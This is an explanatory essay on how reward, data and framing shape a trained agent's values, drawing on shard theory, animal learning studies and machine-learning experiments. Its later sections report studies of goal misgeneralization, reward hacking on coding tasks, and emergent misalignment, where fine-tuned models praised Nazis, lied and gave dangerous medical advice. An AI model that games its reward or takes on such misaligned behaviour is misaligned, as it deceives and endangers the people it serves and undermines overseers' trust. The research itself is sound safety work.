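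As Ngo says, some people surely feel such conflicts as a fault they need to fix, but it is less clear that a trained network would. He observes that people seldom try to systematise their taste in food, and he expects AI systems to face less pressure towards simplicity than human brains do, since they have more capacity and more data. He calls the whole idea very speculative.

### What reflection would do to shards

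Soares thinks that reflection would overturn the values that shard theorists hope to build. In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022), he responds to Turner's story about training an agent to value diamonds. He argues that an agent trained only on diamonds never learns to think very well. Harder tasks would teach it to think, but they would also reward goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or making good use of its memory. By the time the agent can examine its own motives, valuing diamonds is only one of them.

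The outcome depends on how the agent resolves its conflicts, and Soares believes small differences in how it does this have large effects. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand others one after another, yet people have dropped nuclear bombs. Someone who notices this might decide to care more about distant strangers, or to care less about the people in front of them. The stronger feeling doesn't always win. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group, feel slightly uneasy about it, and after some thought decide to stop because of the unease. So even if we could measure the strength of every shard, we wouldn't know which would survive.

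Turner replied in the comments on Soares's essay. Suppose the agent decides mainly by what leads to more diamonds, and it considers adopting a utility function that would produce none. It predicts that result and rejects the function. He therefore expects an agent to keep making a lot of diamonds if its diamond shard is strong when it reconciles its values.

Turner's reply works if the agent foresees the change and can judge it by its current values. It works less well for a series of small revisions, each of which seems to clarify what the agent meant by "diamond" all along. Soares's human examples are mostly of this kind. But they are better evidence for unpredictability than for a single goal, since people who reflect a great deal still end up caring about more than one thing.

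### A bargain that keeps several ends

Defenders of the plural view can accept that capable agents become coherent. Shards that come to terms with one another might agree on a weighted sum,

$$U = w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2 + \dots + w_n u_n,$$

where each $u$ stands for what one shard cares about and each $w$ for its share of influence. This is a single utility function, so an agent that maximises it is immune to money pumps, however many things it cares about.

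Suppose the cleaning robot merges its two sets of weights, and the kitchen set counts for three quarters because most of the robot's training took place in the kitchen. Trash then gets a weight of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5, and charge gets 1.5. Job A scores 6.5 and job B scores 5.5, so the robot takes job A in every room and no longer pays to swap. If most of its training had taken place in the hallway, the weights would be reversed and it would take job B everywhere.

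A value can be a term in the sum without affecting what the agent does, though. Suppose the robot has ten hours to divide between trash and charging. If every hour adds the same amount, it spends all ten on trash, because trash adds 2.5 an hour and charging adds only 1.5. If instead the benefit from each activity grows with the square root of the hours it gets, the robot spends about 7.4 hours on trash and 2.6 on charging. Whether a minor value still affects behavior depends on how quickly the agent's major values reach diminishing returns. Ngo has a similar worry that some shards might form a coalition and leave others with almost no power. For example, a person who once valued honesty for its own sake could become a utilitarian and start lying whenever it helped.

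Pressure towards coherence doesn't determine the weights or the shape of the curves. The weights depend on which values training built, how strong they were when the agent started to reconcile them, and the method it used. Two robots with the same reward function but different amounts of practice in each room could both become fully coherent and still have different goals.

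## Evidence from human and animal motivation

People and animals learn from pleasure and pain all their lives, so their motivations may show how reward shapes a learner's values. Psychological hedonism, a philosophical view much older than machine learning, holds that people ultimately want only their own pleasure, and want food, friends or fame because these bring it. If this were true, it would be some reason to expect agents trained on reward to want reward.

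### Butler and the stone

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from sermons that Joseph Butler, an English bishop, published in the 1720s. Butler argued that eating food pleases a hungry person, and swallowing a stone doesn't, only because the person already has an appetite for food. Since the pleasure depends on the appetite, he reasoned, the appetite must be for food and not for the pleasure.

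Sober (1992) objected that Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism concerns why they want it. Suppose a friend tells Maya that she would love sailing. She expects pleasure, so she starts wanting to sail, and when she does sail, she enjoys it because she had wanted to. The pleasure came after the desire, as Butler says, but she had the desire because she expected pleasure.

*Butler's Stone* (Tilley, 2018) examines an attempt by Lord Kames, an eighteenth-century Scottish judge, to close this gap. Kames argued that a kind deed gratifies only someone who wants to do it, so nobody can look forward to the gratification until she has the desire. Tilley answers that she can look forward to it before she has the desire, because a trusted friend may tell her about it, or the deed may resemble others that pleased her.

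Tilley thinks Butler's premise still shows that the pleasure people usually feel when they get what they want is not evidence for hedonism, though many conclude from it that people were after pleasure. If the pleasure came from satisfying a desire, people would have felt it whatever the reason for that desire. Similarly, a high reward in training does not show that the cleaning robot wanted reward.

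### Desire as what the brain counts as reward

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) notes that people disagree about whether wanting water or knowledge is fundamentally the same state of mind as craving gin or preferring mangoes to peaches. Philosopher Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) proposes that to desire something is for the brain's learning system to treat it as a reward.

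Many neuroscientists think that dopamine cells report roughly the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it predicted:

$$\delta = r - V$$

Suppose juice contributes 1 to $r$. A child who predicted 0.8 gets a signal of 0.2, which strengthens whatever led to the juice. A child who predicted 1 gets no signal from the juice, but would get −1 if it didn't arrive. The juice counts as a reward for both children, so on Schroeder's theory both want it. They want the juice itself, and the signal is only part of what it is to want it. In the same way, a father wants his daughter to be happy if his learning system counts her happiness as a reward.

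Schroeder therefore agrees with shard theorists that people want many things besides pleasure, but he places those wants in the reward system itself, so that system has to respond to learned ideas such as a daughter's happiness. In shard theory, simple inborn circuits supply the reward, and the reward builds values. The accounts differ about someone who keeps helping an old friend although the friend's successes no longer register as rewards. A shard theorist can say she still values the friend, while Schroeder would have to call the helping a habit or attribute it to some other desire.

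A review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to his argument that learning theory reveals what desires are. He reasons that a reward is something one desires, and that learning theory reveals what rewards are. But in ordinary speech a reward is something a person has deserved or worked for, whereas in learning theory it is whatever drives reinforcement. His conclusion doesn't follow if "reward" changes meaning between the premises.

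Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, still ties desire to learning but identifies a desire with the system's prediction that something will be rewarding. This accounts for disappointment better than the original theory does. A diner may long for a dish that she won't find rewarding when it comes, and only the revised theory counts that longing as a desire.

Neither version applies easily to a machine whose rewards are computed outside it. After training, a simple policy network may have no mechanism that treats anything as a reward or predicts one. On Schroeder's theory, it would then have no desires, however purposeful its behavior looked.

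### Making the food worthless

Psychologists can test whether an animal acts in order to get a particular outcome. Adams and Dickinson reported the classic version of this test, called outcome devaluation, in 1981.

First, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, with no lever present, it eats some pellets and the experimenter injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few rounds, the rat refuses the pellets. Other rats get the same pellets and injections at separate times, so they still like the food. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers pellets.

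The lever must deliver no pellets during the test, because otherwise the rat could learn directly that pressing now leads to something nasty. Without pellets, the rat has a reason to press less only if it combines two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. A rat that had only stored a high value for pressing would keep pressing, because nothing has happened since to lower that value. The test therefore distinguishes model-based from model-free learning in an animal.

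The rats pressed less, so they had been pressing for the pellets. But Adams found in 1982 that the effect of devaluation depended on how much the rats had practised. It reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses, but after 500 the rats pressed about as much as those that still liked the food. They were pressing out of habit, even though they would have refused to eat the pellets. Dickinson and colleagues reported a similar effect of long training in 1995.

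Besides the amount of practice, the reward schedule and the available choices also affect whether behavior is goal-directed or habitual. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared rats that earned food after a certain number of presses with rats that earned it for the first press after a certain time. Only the first group pressed less after the food was devalued. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) found that rats trained throughout with a choice of two actions, each earning a different food, remained goal-directed even after long training. So the same reward can produce either goal-directed or habitual behavior, depending on the training conditions.

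The effect of practice has been hard to reproduce in people. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) reported it in volunteers who pressed buttons for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those with three days of training kept responding for that snack, while those with one day cut back. But de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining, and Pool and colleagues (2022) found no reliable overall effect in a study across several laboratories.

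People may form habits and then override them. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had volunteers practise pressing particular keys for particular symbols, then changed which key went with which symbol. Given time to prepare, the volunteers pressed the new keys. When they had to respond very quickly, those who had practised for a long time often pressed the old ones. This fits the idea that a learned influence can persist without controlling what someone does. The result does not support a simple rule that more training turns goals into habits, at least in people.

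### Wanting without liking

Hedonism treats wanting something and enjoying it as closely linked. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades separating the two. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human babies do, so he can measure enjoyment separately from effort. When he and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' reward circuits, the animals stopped seeking food and would have starved if they hadn't been tube-fed, but they still licked their lips at sugar. Stimulating another part of the brain had roughly the opposite effect, making rats eat far more without showing more signs of enjoying it.

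One woman pressed the button for her brain electrode all day, but she may not have done so mainly for pleasure. Berridge has suggested that some electrodes of this kind caused intense wanting more than pleasure.

In a later experiment directly relevant to how values form, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that the appearance of one lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, even though they had not yet tasted salt in this new state.

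Past reward could not have created that attraction, because everything the rats had learned about the lever was bad. Their brains must have recomputed its value from their present need. Context changed what the rats wanted, as shard theory expects, but it did so through an inborn appetite that experience had never trained. A shard theorist can add such appetites to the list of inborn circuits, but would then be explaining more of motivation by those circuits and less by past reinforcement.

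### Two bets and two answers

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people contradict themselves about gambles in a regular way. A typical pair looks like this:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94 |

Many people choose a safe bet over a long shot when asked which they would rather play. The same people often put a higher price on the long shot when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In one experiment, 127 of 173 people priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet.

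Suppose Ann prefers a safe bet to a long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $5. A trader can sell her the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $3.80, leaving her with no bet and a loss of $1.20. When Chu and Chu (1990) had traders exploit people like this, most of them stopped contradicting themselves after a few rounds, which gives some support to the view that losses push agents towards coherence.

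There are simpler explanations for Ann's reversal than two values, one for safety and one for big prizes, each activated by a different question. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) traced most such reversals to people overpricing the long shot. When asked about dollars, people seem to focus on the $16 and then adjust too little for the two-in-three chance of losing, which would be a mistake in pricing rather than a sign of a second value.

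Some of the pattern may also be noise. Noise that affected both bets equally should produce the opposite contradiction about as often, but that contradiction is less common. Careless pricing can produce larger errors for the long shot, though, because no sensible price for the safe bet exceeds $4. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010) found that when payments gave people a reason to answer truthfully, stable preferences plus random error could account for the results.

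Whichever explanation is right, these experiments change the form of the question while Ann's situation stays the same, whereas the robot with two shards faced the same question in two rooms. Preference reversals are therefore good evidence that people don't just read their answers off a fixed ranking, but much weaker evidence that values are tied to contexts.

### How people divide up the possibilities

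People have to decide what their options are before they can weigh them. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that this step is part of what a person values. Her main example is Masha, who grew up as a religious Jew and is now an atheist. Masha no longer cares about the rule against mixing meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks "meat or dairy?" and ends up with a different meal than if she had asked "spicy or mild?". Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly holds her old values.

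The obvious reply is that a way of dividing things up only reflects values that lie elsewhere. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. For example, an engineer who wants a robot to escape from hedge mazes can score each possible map by how good a plan it allows, minus a penalty for using it. A simple grid that allows a plan worth 10 and has a penalty of 2 scores 8, while a detailed three-dimensional model that allows a plan worth 11 and has a penalty of 6 scores 5. She picks the grid, and anyone who knew the reward and the penalties could have predicted her choice.

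Aronowitz argues that the way people divide up experience makes a contribution of its own, since their current values neither produce nor predict the divisions. In one experiment that Aronowitz cites, French speakers watching silent actions were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, in line with how their languages use verbs. Similarly, Masha's question about lunch comes from her past.

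Aronowitz's argument is less convincing for Hamza, who always picks whatever he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single panes with double panes, although he knows that the coating matters far more for birds. Aronowitz calls him ambivalent about birds. But if a reminder would get him to buy coated glass, it seems more natural to say that he cares about birds and wasn't paying attention. Masha is a better case because her habit of thought comes from something she once cared about. Aronowitz adds that she knows of no study testing whether past values survive in this form.

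The ways an agent divides up a problem affect its behaviour as values do, even if they are not values. Two cleaning robots could get the same reward for clean floors but act differently because one plans by room and the other by kind of trash. A language model's ways of dividing up a problem come largely from text it was trained on before it received any reward, so the reply that works for the maze robot is unlikely to work for a language model.

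### The objection from heritability

Shard theory assumes that most of the brain's circuits start out roughly random and that simple inborn reward circuits then shape them. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that this assumption is close to a blank-slate view. He points to studies in which political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable, while growing up in the same household makes little difference. Polderman and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of more than 14 million pairs of twins and estimated that the average heritability of all the traits covered was 49 per cent.

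Heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with differences in their genes:

$$h^2 = \frac{\text{genetic variance}}{\text{total variance}}$$

Researchers often estimate heritability from twins. If identical twins' scores for religiosity correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.3, the gap of 0.2 reflects about half of the genetic effect, because fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Doubling the gap gives an estimate of 0.4. The method has known weaknesses. In *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, Sasha Gusev, a leading critic of twin studies, points out that it counts interactions between genes and the shared home as genetic.

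Even a perfect heritability estimate wouldn't measure how much of a value is inborn. Genes give nearly everyone two feet, but the heritability of having two feet is close to zero, because most people who lack one lost it in an accident. A learned value can also be completely heritable. Suppose a group of children all drink the same juice equally often, and their genes make their sugar circuits fire more or less strongly. Each child learns to want juice from reward, but all the differences in how much they want it come from their genes, so the heritability of wanting juice is 100 per cent.

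Pope and Byrnes both answered Miller's argument from heritability. Pope guessed that genes explain roughly half of the variation in values, and said shard theory concerns how they do it. Byrnes offered an explanation for Miller's point that many traits become more heritable with age. For example, a girl whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing can't adopt those ideas until she encounters them, and she probably has by adulthood.

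The evidence from humans and animals doesn't settle how much motivation is inborn. Turner argued that the inborn part is small. Each person's concept of death develops in different brain cells, he said, so genes can't connect that concept to fear in advance. Miller called this argument a failure of imagination, because genes build fingers even though nobody can trace how they do it. Turner agreed that evolution had selected people who avoid death, but he thought it had done so through cruder signals that genes can specify.

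Animal experiments suggest that these signals are fairly specific. Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave rats flavoured water along with lights and noise. Rats that then became ill avoided the flavour, while rats that got a shock avoided the lights and noise. Cook and Mineka (1989) showed laboratory-raised monkeys videos of other monkeys apparently panicking at toy snakes or at flowers. The viewers learned to fear the snakes but not the flowers. In both experiments the animals had to learn, but they learned some associations much more readily than others.

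Shard theory's mechanism is therefore still possible, but its picture of the newborn is too simple. People are also a less useful guide to AI as a result. In the exchange with Miller, one of the theory's two founders said that if the brain didn't learn mostly from scratch, he would put less weight on the mechanism, because evolution might have found other ways to shape values.

### From animals to trained networks

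Results from animals are most useful as counterexamples. A rat that works for food it refuses to eat is enough to refute the claim that a learner must want whatever its training rewarded. Such results don't establish how often networks will do the same, because rats and networks differ. A rat's inborn biases come from evolution, while a network's come from its design, starting weights and earlier training. A rat also keeps learning from reward, whereas developers usually stop updating a model's weights before release.

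Byrnes also pointed out that programmers have more control over a network than parents have over a child. Programmers write the reward themselves and can, at least in principle, inspect the network while giving it, whereas parents can't see their children's thoughts or trigger their reward circuits directly. Better tools for doing this might let programmers build values more reliably than any upbringing could, so the unpredictability of human values need not carry over to trained agents.

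The devaluation test is easier to apply to trained models than its results are. An experimenter can train a model to pursue something, freeze its weights, tell it that the thing no longer matters, and see whether it continues. In the rat experiments, researchers counted continued pressing as a habit only if the rats refused the pellets, since a rat that still liked them would have pressed too. Experiments on models need the same kind of check, because a model that continues may have failed to register the statement or treated it as false.

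## How data, framing and starting point change the values learned under one reward

Networks are easier to experiment on than rats because researchers can train the same network twice on the same reward, changing only the situations it meets, the wording around a task or its starting weights. If the reward alone determined an agent's values, these changes would have little effect on them.

### One reward and two possible values

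Suppose the cleaning robot's policy has just two inputs. One is 1 when the object ahead is trash, which is the goal its designers have in mind, and the other is 1 when the object is red. The robot approaches the object with probability

$$P(\text{approach}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_{\text{goal}}\,x_{\text{goal}} + w_{\text{red}}\,x_{\text{red}})}}.$$

As in the earlier example, every piece of trash in training is red, so the two inputs always occur together. Both weights start at 0, so the probability of approaching is 0.5. The robot approaches a piece of trash and receives a reward of 1. The gradient for each weight is one minus the probability, multiplied by the input, which is 0.5. With a step size of 1, both weights rise to 0.5.

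The robot now approaches red trash with probability 0.73. It approaches a red cushion and a piece of blue trash with probability 0.62 each, and the reward did not favour either of these two over the other.

More training of the same kind doesn't change the difference between the two weights, because each update changes both by the same amount. Suppose two robots train until their weights add up to 4, so that each approaches red trash 98 per cent of the time and their training records look the same. The first began with both weights at 0. It ends with both at 2, and approaches a red cushion or blue trash 88 per cent of the time. The second began with a weight of 2 on red and 0 on trash. It ends with 3 on red and 1 on trash, and approaches the cushion 95 per cent of the time and the blue trash 73 per cent of the time.

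The strength of an input also affects learning. If red registered as 2 instead of 1, the first reward would raise its weight by 1, and the robot would then approach the cushion with probability 0.88.

New data can separate two equal weights. If the robot from the earlier example, with both weights at 0.5, approaches a red cushion and receives −1, its weight on red falls by 0.38, to 0.12. Its weight on trash stays at 0.5 because no trash was in view. The robot is now more likely to approach blue trash than a red cushion. The same reward could have separated the weights earlier, but only in a situation where red and trash earned different amounts.

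### Different rewards with one best policy

The reverse also happens: very different rewards can favour the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied what designers can add to a reward without changing which policy is best. A designer may give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add this bonus to every step from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor:

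$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A corridor has a left end, a middle and an exit on the right. Reaching the exit earns 1 and ends the episode, no other step earns a reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the middle has a potential of 5 and the other two places have a potential of 0, a step into the middle adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward, and a step out of it subtracts 5. The new reward is therefore 4.5 for reaching the middle and 1 − 5 = −4 for reaching the exit.

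Going to the exit is still best with those numbers. A robot that walks from the left end straight to the exit earns 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, the same as under the original reward. If it walks to the middle and back, it earns 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. Someone who read the numbers as a list of goals would wrongly expect the robot to seek the middle and avoid the exit.

Without the penalty for leaving the middle, the agent would earn more by never exiting. If the designer gave a reward of 4.5 for each arrival in the middle and never subtracted it, walking to the exit would earn 5.4, while shuttling forever between the left end and the middle would earn about 23.7. Something like this happened in 1998, when a simulated cyclist rewarded for moving closer to its destination learned to ride in circles. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of this sort to bonuses that don't come from a potential.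 They also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, only additions that come from a potential and rescaling of the whole reward are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

Two rewards with the same best policy could produce different agents, since real training usually stops before reaching that policy. For some learning methods, the difference between the rewards is equivalent to a difference in starting point. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial estimates of return include the potentials makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the bonuses.

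### Agents that ran past the coin

Much larger networks than the two-input robot's have made the same kind of mistake. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the level, and during training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, dodging enemies as skilfully as before. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something that merely coincided with the intended goal in training.

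An agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident, so the success rate can hide the fact that it isn't seeking the coin. In a later paper also titled *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The standard agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and continued past it.

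When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents became much better at going for it, and more random placement helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The 2023 paper reports that an agent generalised to the intended goal when it went on learning, without reward, in levels where the coin had been moved. If so, even unrewarded experience can affect which goal an agent pursues.

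A little variety in the training data isn't always enough to stop agents from relying on an imperfect cue. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top-right corner of a maze, then widened the area where the cheese could appear. The agents did better as the area grew, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted the cheese's location exactly.

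In another maze, the agent earned reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, they found that it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Pursuing either the colour or the shape would have earned the same reward in training, so the preference for colour must have come from the network, its inputs or the training method.

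Besides a policy, the CoinRun agents had a critic, which estimated returns during training. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character stood against the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. To test whether the policy had learned to seek the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. If it had, the character should have stopped there, but it ran straight through in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The critic had learned to give high estimates at the wall and the policy had learned to move right, although only the coin produced a reward.

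Langosco and colleagues found these mistakes consistently when they repeated training with different random seeds. The outcome was therefore fairly predictable from the reward, levels, network design and training method together, but not from the reward alone.

### A maze network with two pulls

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the cheese-seeking networks, which had trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five block. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. To find out what decided between them, the researchers took about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes split at some square and predicted the network's choice from three distances. Their predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing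 "cheese".

The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese predicted the network's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. A network with a single, fixed trade-off between cheese and corner might also prefer nearby cheese, because it takes fewer steps to reach. But for the same number of steps, this network seemed more likely to choose cheese that was closer in a straight line, such as cheese just behind a wall. This resembles the robot whose weights changed with the room. However, the result is statistical and doesn't come from a test in which only the context changed, and the three distances leave many of the network's choices unexplained.

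The network has 128 grids of activations, called channels, about halfway through, and 11 of them appeared to track where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activations in those 11 with ones from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

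They then set one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network to a high value. The network often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track its location. They could not steer the network to some destinations, especially those far from the path to the top-right corner.

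The researchers could also change the network's attraction to the cheese and to the corner separately. They recorded activations with and without cheese in a maze and subtracted the difference while the network ran, which made it much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner strengthened its tendency to go there. Applying both edits at once produced both effects, without the interference they had expected. This is reasonable evidence for two influences in one network. It would be stronger if the edits had worked in both directions, but adding the cheese difference didn't make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it avoid the corner. Researchers have since used the same technique on language models, including with the persona vectors for flattery.

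### When the reward pays for the means

The agents that ran past the coin had a correct reward. Langosco and colleagues found another mistake of this kind in a game that rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The agents learned to pursue keys as an end rather than a means. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agents collected every key before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes an agent even tried to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held.

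Designers can also build a confusion between means and ends into the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that learns only from her choice may serve her more vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

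The main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state with a reward of -1, and then a goal state with a large reward $M$, after which it returns to the common state. Suppose $M$ is 100 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. A full cycle then takes about 102 steps and earns a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

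Now suppose the designer's reward is correct except in the intermediate state, where it gives 5 instead of −1. A full cycle earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there permanently. Under the true reward it loses 1 per step, and no policy can do worse.

In the corridor, a large change to the reward did not change which policy was best. In this example, a change of only 6 turns the best policy into the worst, even though the goal is worth 100. The corridor bonus was the difference between two potentials, so the robot lost the same amount when it left the middle. Here the agent collects the bonus again for every step it stays.

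Marklund and colleagues think common methods of learning a reward from people's choices produce this error. People judge a step partly by what it will lead to, but the usual method assumes they judge only the reward they see. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and comparisons between single steps, the method learns people's expectations of future reward and treats them as the reward itself. With longer sequences, it learns a mixture of the two.

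Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ibarz and others, in which agents played Atari games using rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the character must climb a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung. Apart from such cases, evidence from realistic settings is thin. The theorem about slight errors covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues accept that their exact definition of the error probably won't hold in practice.

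An agent stuck on the ladder may be pursuing its reward perfectly well. The example therefore shows that small errors in an objective can have large effects even when the agent learns to pursue it, but not that an agent's values differ from its training objective.

### Insecure code and the reasons for asking

Training data can have unintended effects on language models. In 2025, Betley and others further trained models such as GPT-4o on coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security hole. The users in these examples hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the finding.

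The training used imitation rather than reward. Each update made a supplied answer more likely, much as a fixed reward of 1 would have if the model had written the answer itself.

Two control experiments helped explain the effect. In one, models trained on the same requests with secure code did not become broadly misaligned. In the other, the answers were still insecure, but users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Those models didn't appear to become misaligned either. What the models learned from the same insecure code, beyond how to write it, depended on why the user wanted it.

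Dubiński and colleagues later found that the second control could still produce misalignment. They added a note about preparing class materials, similar to the notes in training, to ordinary questions. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational requests gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time with the note and almost never without it. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note. In GPT-4o the effect was only 0.3 per cent. So the stated purpose still mattered, but in GPT-4.1 it had partly confined the misalignment to prompts resembling the training data instead of preventing it.

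How often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code depended on context. It gave them about 20 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task.

New training may cause some misalignment by weakening earlier safety training, whatever the new data teach. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers made the models more misaligned, but the most upvoted ones also had a broad effect. Weakened safety training can't be the whole explanation, because the secure code in Betley's experiment did no such damage.

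### Diluting, retraining and giving permission

Mixing in good data can leave the problem in place in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

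The gap was larger with insecure code. When 90 per cent of the training examples were insecure code and 10 per cent were helpful chat, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. With a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to answer in the form of a Python string, the figure rose to 25 per cent. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code, instead of mixing helpful chat into it, reduced the figure under the same prompt to 0.41 per cent.

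Another approach, called inoculation prompting, keeps the bad behaviour in training but changes how the instructions describe it. MacDiarmid and others tested it in 2025 with reinforcement learning of the kind Anthropic uses to train Claude. Their models had learned to get high scores on coding tasks by cheating, and had become misaligned in other ways too. Dubiński and colleagues report that emergent misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent when the instructions said such cheating was allowed.

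With permission, cheating earned no less reward, but the model learned to cheat in a different situation, because its instructions are part of the text it responds to. A model that has permission can cheat without disobeying anyone. MacDiarmid and others suggest that the instruction breaks a link, learned in pretraining, between cheating and wider bad behaviour. If so, the effect of a reward depends on what the model already associates with the rewarded behaviour, perhaps including the sort of character who would cheat.

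Ordinary safety training was less thorough. After the models had learned to cheat, further training with human feedback removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model acted on its own through tools. Anthropic has since started using inoculation prompting when training Claude.

Inoculation has weaknesses, at least when models learn by imitation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Hitler would, using a small number of examples in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used that format. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples almost eliminated this behaviour in nine of the ten models they trained, when there was no system prompt. But repeating the instruction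 after training brought the behaviour back nearly every time. Similar instructions often did too, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could have this effect.

These results may not carry over to Anthropic's method, where the model learns from answers it wrote itself under the same instructions. Dubiński and colleagues tried to imitate that condition with a dataset of deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, 11.6 per cent of its replies were misaligned under the original instruction, compared with 21.6 per cent when it learned from another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 6.3 to 3.1 per cent. The study did not include full reinforcement learning, so it is still uncertain how much misalignment remains in deployed models after inoculation.

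### Tracking stances through post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models repeatedly during training, because comparing models only afterwards can't show when a difference arose. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92 per cent.

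The first stage of post-training, in which the models learned to imitate example answers, changed them most. Training a Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same starting model on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, raised that probability by only 0.01 and instead made the model more supportive of immigration.

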